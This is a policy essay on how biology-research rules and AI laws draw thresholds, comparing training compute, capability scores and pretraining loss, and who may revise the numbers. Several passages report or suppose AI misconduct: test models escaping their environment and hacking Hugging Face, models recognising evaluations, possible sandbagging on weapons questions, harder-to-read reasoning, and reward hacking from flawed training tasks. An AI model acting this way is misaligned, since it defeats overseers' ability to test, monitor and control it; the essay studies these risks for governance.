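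A study of how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug meets the first part of the definition if it is likely to produce resistant bacteria. Reviewers could then decide either way on whether the consequences would be severe, because the disease is slow and treatable but a resistant strain might burden hospitals. Under another footnote, they must also weigh any contribution to medicines or vaccines against the possible harm. The same experiment might therefore be fundable as part of drug development but not as basic research.

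*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a statement from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says that the policy combines several complex and subjective policies into "a single, clear standard". It also says that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research. Combining the rules makes them easier to find, but the policy's test of "significant negative societal consequences" is more subjective than a list of 15 agents and toxins. Lipsitch said in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies' application of the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

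The penalties make caution more likely. Researchers must state in writing whether the policy covers their proposals, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not. A scientist who is unsure could ask for a review, which may take 90 days, or choose a safer topic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a republished news report, quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall as saying that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The policy could have that effect even if officials did not intend it.

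Part of the policy bars federal funding for all life-science research in a "country of concern", and it defines life science as the study or use of living organisms. Read literally, the ban would cover a study of what pandas eat in China. No earlier version had excluded such plainly harmless work, but this ban is partly meant to keep American money and expertise away from rivals.

Purely computational work is exempt from the ban, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Developers may therefore still train AI models on biological data. The exemption ends when someone proposes to make a newly designed agent in a laboratory. Universities that take federal money must check all their research and report privately funded work that meets either definition. Companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy, and extending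 the ban to everyone would require a new law.

By late 2026 the policy was in force but not fully implemented. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had its own rules, and gave agencies 120 days from 20 July to publish guidance. A week after that period ended on 17 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed NIH's guidance as pending. Huxiu reported that 40 projects were still paused in September, including antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. In August NIH had also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA Guidelines with rules for all biohazards.

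| Version | What it took in | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (advice only) | Seven classes of effect, in any microbe | Work on dangerous organisms without one of those effects |
| DURC policy, 2012 | Federally funded work with one of 15 agents and one of seven effects | SARS, MERS, mousepox and every other unlisted agent |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Other pathogens; most work on natural viruses; ten projects that NIH later released |
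| Health department framework, 2017 | Work likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Surveillance, vaccine development and natural pathogens; viruses that spread widely but kill few of those infected |
| Combined policy, 2024 | Longer lists of agents and effects; enhanced pandemic pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease | Most privately funded research |
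| Executive order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin, with one of seven outcomes and significant societal consequences; in practice, many tuberculosis studies | Privately funded research, pending further measures |
| Policy on high-risk research, 2026 | Any harmful biological agent, with one of seven outcomes and significant negative consequences; all federally funded life science in countries of concern | Most purely computational work; companies without federal funding |

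## Which measure finds the most dangerous models?

Rules for dangerous biology kept switching between lists that anyone could check and descriptions of harm that experts had to interpret. In AI, training compute is easier to check than capability, but capability is more closely related to harm. Which measure better identifies dangerous models is partly a question of fact, and OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in late 2026 that help answer it.

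### Leading models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably fewer. Some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier of AI ability. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reported a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pre-training.

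American frontier laws set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, so most of the year's Claude models were probably not frontier models in the legal sense. California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so most of these models probably didn't need one. Anthropic publishes long reports anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could release similar models without doing so.

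The outsiders had some reason to guess that later models had crossed the threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and "most" could leave out the ones that matter. Vladimir Nesov, who tries to work out the size of AI models from prices and hardware, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov had previously put an earlier Opus model at 3 × 10^26, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The revised guess is about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens in all:

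6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Changing two assumptions cut the estimate for the model by three quarters, from well above the American threshold to below it, so outside estimates are a weak basis for deciding who is covered.

If Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold covers the Claude models that Anthropic considers most dangerous and misses only the next tier. If they used less, it misses models that Anthropic judged able to help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a few training compute figures.

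Kaplan expects the problem to grow. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments and produce training data. A company's total compute may therefore be a good guide to its prospects, even when the amount used for a single model reveals little about that model.

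### The Hugging Face incident

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who made the same disclosure that day, said that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed this although no rule required it to. California held that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

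McCandlish apparently meant that at least one of the models involved had used too little compute to count as a frontier model. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so the claim must depend on information from somebody else. OpenAI's response suggests that the law also has a gap for frontier models still in training or evaluation. In August it asked California to extend the law to these models and to have developers monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information.

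Both explanations may be right, and each needs a different fix. Developers would not have to report a break-in during testing just because the compute threshold was lowered. OpenAI's amendment alone would not cover a test model that had used fewer than 10^26 operations, since it would still not count as a frontier model.

### How fast a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take a thirty-sixth as many in two years. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

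| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |

At sixfold a year, a model with this ability could be below the American threshold within eight months and below the European one within two years. Even the threefold gain takes it to the American threshold in a year.

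But these are averages for general ability, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall more slowly. Nesov estimates that the pre-training improvements that became available in 2026 reduce the compute needed about threefold. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, matching it would still take about 10^26. backslashN had called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which no developer has published.

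More models are crossing the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 will have done so by 2030, assuming that developers keep spending more on ever larger training runs. That total may be wrong, because such projections rely partly on estimates for models whose developers publish nothing, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of those estimates are too high. Still, a fixed threshold can become both more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive over time, as cheaper computing brings more unremarkable models above it and better methods allow more remarkable models to stay below it.

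### Distillation and thinking time

A distilled model can have very little compute of its own. Suppose a leading model with 400 billion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Another company has it write 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 10 billion parameters on the result. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six:

writing the text: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

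training the new model: 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Even a law that counted both steps would count only 1.7 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of the compute used to train the original and well below every frontier threshold. A model that small would probably lack much of its teacher's knowledge, but it might keep the part that a malicious user wanted. To cover it, a compute-based law would have to count a share of the teacher's training compute or treat distillation from a covered model as a separate trigger. New York dropped a clause that made distillation a trigger, but an Arizona bill contains one, according to the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*.

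Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a distilled model needs a teacher, so the threshold still identifies where an ability first appears. This reply has been weaker since Anthropic's disclosure, because it assumes that the teacher is above the threshold.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also list designs that need less computation, such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They worry that a compute threshold will push developers toward such designs, or make them stop training just short of the threshold and release a more error-prone model. Stopping short seems unlikely while the main consequence of crossing the threshold is having to file a report, since a company competing for customers has little reason to sell a worse product to avoid that. Developers might have more reason to stop short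 if crossing the threshold required a licence.

A model's training compute also doesn't reflect how much computation it uses to answer a question. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around ever larger pre-training just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it uses about 2 × 10^17, or 2,000 times as much, and it may solve a problem that it couldn't solve by answering immediately.

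Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of this gain came from the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, which American laws do count. Long reasoning costs money each time a model does it, so it helps a government or a rich company more than a lone amateur.

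### What capability tests miss

Testing what a model can do avoids all of these problems but has others, most of which make a model look weaker than it is. A model may fail a dangerous task only because it had a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. Completing the task does show that the model is capable of it, unless it had seen the answer in training.

Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and two careful teams can get different results. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 147.06 (90% confidence interval 145.34 to 148.51), while Anthropic scored it at 149 using an internal version of the same index. A law with a threshold of 148 would cover o3 under Anthropic's score but not under Epoch's. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic also tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public settings, so it did not compare the two companies'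 models under the same conditions.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Kaplan reported scores from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, for four models that went through later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, at 2.67. Kaplan took this as preliminary evidence that stronger pre-trained models are easier to align. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested.

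That audit examined how models behave, not what they are able to do, and it does not show that any model hid an ability. But a model that can distinguish a test from real use could deliberately do badly on questions about weapons, and examiners could not tell from the low score whether it was unable or unwilling to do better. They can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request.

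The other weakness is timing, because a law that required tests only at release would miss stronger models that companies had not released. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest model was one it used only internally. It scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had on sale. OpenAI also had an unreleased model stronger than those it had released. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies with access much like that of staff. This would help, but someone would still have to decide which unfinished models the evaluators test and when.

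### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a third measure, which falls somewhere between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare how well their models predict text at the end of pre-training. The tester takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

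loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased model had 0.732. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.47, 2.14 and 2.08.

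Loss is a better measure than an operation count because it also reflects efficiency gains from better algorithms and cleaner data, which lower it even when compute stays the same. It is also available before reinforcement learning begins, does not run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not claim to know which. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

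OpenAI's loss could soon reach the first limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. However, the sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

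Kaplan welcomed the publication but objected to using loss as the limit, mainly because loss does not reflect changes made to a model after pre-training. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's own older models, whose abilities were scored using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
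| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, so the gap is more than four doublings. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most.

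The figures for Anthropic's more recent models are kinder to Pachocki's proposal.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |

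Ranking these seven models by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by ability. Only one of the 21 pairs, Opus 5.5 and the August model, is reversed. Some agreement is expected, since both measures improve over time. Still, the result suggests that loss is a fair guide within one company while its later training stays much the same, but a bad one when that training changes, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Heim and Koessler attached the same condition to their defence of compute.

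Loss is harder to compare between companies because each has measured it on its own data and divides text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one company's software splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other's splits it into 15, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any shared limit than they are. That gives Anthropic a reason of its own to dislike the idea, though it doesn't fix the problem with the figures for o3. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove the problem with tokens.

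A developer could also deliberately make its model's loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite. A subtler version might assign a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the text. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the total loss, raising the average by about 0.14, nearly the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers would not pay for a better loss, so the trick costs the company almost nothing. Kaplan argues that faking a poor capability score is riskier because the company has to either sell a worse product or lie.

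Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a badly designed task can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the goal. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

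Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party ran it. They think a shared test text would be fairly easy to make and that auditors would notice the cruder tricks. An incomplete measure may well be better than none for slowing AI down, but to find dangerous models it must be paired with one that registers later training. Kaplan proposes adding an overall ability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

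### The missing data

Nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison for compute, because the table's seven Anthropic models have published losses and ability scores but no operation counts. A column of operation counts would fill that gap, ideally with separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Other developers would have to publish the same figures, with loss measured on a shared text and ability tested at several levels of thinking time.

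Even then, the ability score would only be a proxy for danger. Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards, have the same compute and the same loss but are not equally easy to misuse. And if researchers decide which models are dangerous by testing their capabilities, capability tests will be the best measure by definition. A fair comparison needs independent evidence of danger, such as experiments that measure how much a model helps real people with a hazardous task, or records of actual incidents.

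With such data, a regulator could count how many dangerous models any threshold misses and how many other models it covers unnecessarily. In an invented set of 40 models, suppose 5 can help an amateur make a weapon. A threshold of 10^26 covers 12 models, including 3 of the dangerous ones, so it misses 2 and produces 9 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 covers 25 models, including all 5 dangerous ones, but raises the number of false alarms to 20.

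If the developers of those 20 only have to run a set of tests and send in the results, the tradeoff is probably worth it. This is the best argument for keeping compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed. The filter has to be set low enough that it misses few dangerous models, but it doesn't have to rank models by danger. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a similar use of compute tiers in the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI. The rule requires notification of certain deals above 10^23 operations and prohibits them above 10^25, or above 10^24 if the system was trained mainly on biological sequences.

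Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence that a compute threshold of 10^26 is now too high for a filter, and Anthropic itself favours a lower one. It is weaker evidence against using compute at all. A regulator could also use the filter to find developers instead of models, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid, and require them to test all their strong models, including those that used less compute. The filter would still miss a company that only distils other companies' models. Officials would have to learn about it another way, perhaps from a public benchmark result or a warning from the developer whose model it copied.

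## Who draws the line and who can move it?

A threshold that no longer identifies the right models stays in force until someone with the authority changes it. Anthropic's compute figures suggest that the American threshold of 10^26 operations no longer identifies them. Developers, legislatures, agencies and the White House each control part of the boundary and have used that control in very different ways.

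### Developers that classify themselves

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a set of models for programmers. It did not publish a system card, the safety report that AI companies usually release with a new model. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. No law required a report, so OpenAI could decide both what "frontier" meant and whether its own product qualified.

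Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency and pointed out that each company chooses whether to publish one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more necessary, because a more capable model could pose more risk. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the model introduced no new ways for people to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card. The same day, OpenAI launched a web page for its models' safety test results.

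Heidecke's reply is reasonable for dangers that grow with ability. If o3 couldn't help an amateur make a weapon, a weaker model from the same company probably couldn't either. The reply is less convincing about behaviour, because two models of similar ability can behave differently. Soon after the release, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o did after similar training.

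OpenAI had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would report on significant new models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, so it needed a report if "current" meant July 2023, but not if it meant the day of release, when stronger models were already available. OpenAI, which would have had to write the report, chose the reading itself. Britain's 2023 definition had the same ambiguity.

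In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity but released it without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. The company answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this one could. OpenAI had written an ambiguous sentence in the framework that allowed both readings.

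Anthropic has drawn its own boundary more widely, as with its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. That was also Anthropic's decision, and its future leaders could reverse it.

SB 53 replaced the loose word "frontier" with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers still count the operations themselves and don't have to tell California when a model falls below the threshold. Most of 2026's Claude models fell below it, which outsiders learned only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

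### How the state bills shrank

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he wrote that the bill might give the public a false sense of security because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. Most of the bill's opponents in the technology industry had made nearly the opposite complaint, that it covered too much. Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

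Newsom's point about small models has held up well, since distillation and better algorithms can now make them more capable. But it was an odd reason to veto SB 1047, because a bill that misses some dangerous models may still cover others. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and doesn't address smaller models either.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile when the bills' duties are compared. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents and report incidents, so a misplaced boundary has less serious consequences. The veto still had one lasting effect on the boundary. SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the compute threshold from 2027, and California has not given any agency that power since.

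Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before they passed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes made to "address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The latest amendments had gone into print only days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

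The higher revenue test matters most to a company whose revenue falls between the old and new thresholds. Suppose a developer with $300 million in revenue trains one model above 10^26 operations. Under the earlier version, it would have counted as a large developer and would have needed a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the final version, it must publish a report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but the report doesn't have to cover the model's dangers. The company must also report critical safety incidents and may not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

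Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. In the final text, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This helps explain why California did not treat OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face as reportable, regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. The federal FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition. A legislature can therefore greatly narrow a frontier law without changing the definition of a frontier model.

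The most far-reaching amendment removed a provision that would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the bill, arguing in part that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, called this misleading because the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on compute for their final training runs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that spending threshold and the clause on distilled models with California's wording.

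The $500 million revenue test now mostly replaces the old cost test by sparing small companies the heavier duties, but nothing replaced the distillation clause. The definition is now nearly uniform across states, so companies don't have to count operations differently in New York and California. However, the states' definitions now also share the same gaps.

### Who may change the number

Almost everyone who defends numerical thresholds accepts that they need updating. In 2025 comments to California's working group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that a gradual rise in risk is no reason to avoid a sharp cutoff, since governments routinely use sharp cutoffs for such risks. It also warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. Laws and bills differ on who may update the thresholds and in which direction.

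| Scheme | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Up or down | When necessary |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A California agency | Up or down | From 2027 |
| SB 53 | California's legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
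| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An under secretary at the US Commerce Department | Up only | Review at least every two years |

The European Commission has the broadest power. It can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The AI Act requires the Commission to make changes when needed to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the test. As of April 2026, it had not committed to an amendment.

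California's process is slower. If the Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold in its first report and the legislature passes it during 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, developers would by then need only a sixth as much compute to match a model trained at the recommended threshold. An annual report gives legislators a regular reason to reconsider the threshold, but the companies that won the 2025 amendments can lobby against each change.

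Under the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, the under secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending tests, but has no matching power to lower them. Yet the bill also requires the under secretary to set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking account of gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency.

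Those gains are often a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose that when the Act takes effect, the ability to help an amateur make a new weapon requires 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^26. With a sixfold gain each year, it would require about 8 × 10^24 two years later, when the first review is due. The under secretary might find that several companies have such models, all trained with less than 10^26 operations. Under the bill's criteria, the threshold should then be below 10^25, but the under secretary could only publish a finding that no increase is warranted. The companies would have no duties under the Act until Congress changed it.

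The same review could also shrink the class. If many harmless models had passed 10^26, the under secretary could remove them by raising the threshold to 5 × 10^26. A dangerous model that later appeared at 2 × 10^26 would then be outside the Act. An agency can usually repeal its own regulations, so a court might let a later official go back to 10^26, but going lower would still take a new law. States might not be able to regulate the model either, since the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and courts would have to decide whether that override covers models below the threshold.

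A one-way rule stops an agency from extending its authority to companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and it gives start-ups some certainty. It also suits revenue and spending tests, because inflation slowly brings smaller companies above any fixed sum, and compute thresholds meant to follow the largest models, which keep growing. But the bill's stated aim is to cover models that present catastrophic risk, and that requires the official to be able to lower the figure. Congress could replace "increase" with "adjust" and require a longer comment period, or the approval of both houses, for any reduction.

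### One model at a time

The US executive has shown that it can act without a threshold. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating the category of "covered frontier models". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the order as establishing a voluntary framework for evaluation and early access. Developers could give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

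On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. It used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The government removed the controls about two and a half weeks later (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*), and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

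*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, calls the voluntary framework a licensing system in practice. Companies are less free to refuse once they have seen the government take a competitor's product off the market. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders had little way to check how officials were applying it.

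One clear advantage of deciding case by case is that officials can act on a dangerous model however little compute its developer used. Within days, they could stop a distilled model that no frontier law covers. Even Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, objects to how it did so in June. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he calls the method "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

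When the European Commission singles out a model below its threshold, it must apply the criteria in the AI Act, so a developer can check its model against them beforehand and argue about them afterwards. A decision about two named products leaves other developers to guess which feature of the models mattered. They may respond by being more careful or by staying on good terms with the officials who decide.

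### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 threshold

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. People who wanted less regulation objected to which companies the bill would cover, while people who wanted more objected to what the government could do about a covered model.

The draft grew out of the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework would cover only developers that make models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP and that have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. Anthropic added that the compute needed for a dangerous model might fall, and that a capability threshold might then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

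Anthropic's position on thresholds has moved in both directions. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which it published in 2025, gave revenue of around $100 million or research or capital spending of around $1 billion as example cutoffs for exempting smaller developers. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September, it accepted the law's $500 million revenue test but listed the 10^26 compute threshold among the points to build on. By June 2026 it was proposing a compute threshold one-tenth of California's and a revenue test five times its own 2025 example.

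David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, criticized the lower figure the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but predicted that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. On 30 November he added that the figure was about 100 times lower than the leading models' roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

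If "frontier" means the most advanced models, Sacks has a point. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold that a 2023 model would pass is a poor way to identify the leaders of late 2026. A training run of 10^25 operations also costs only about $7 million, on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, which many funded start-ups could pay.

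His comparison with 10^27 is weaker, because Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that some models at the frontier are less than ten times above the proposed threshold, not a hundred.

If the threshold is meant to follow danger, 10^25 is also less strict than it looks. SB 1047's 10^26 dates from 2024, and developers now need less compute for the same general ability. Two years of improvement at threefold and sixfold a year would reduce 10^26 to

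10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

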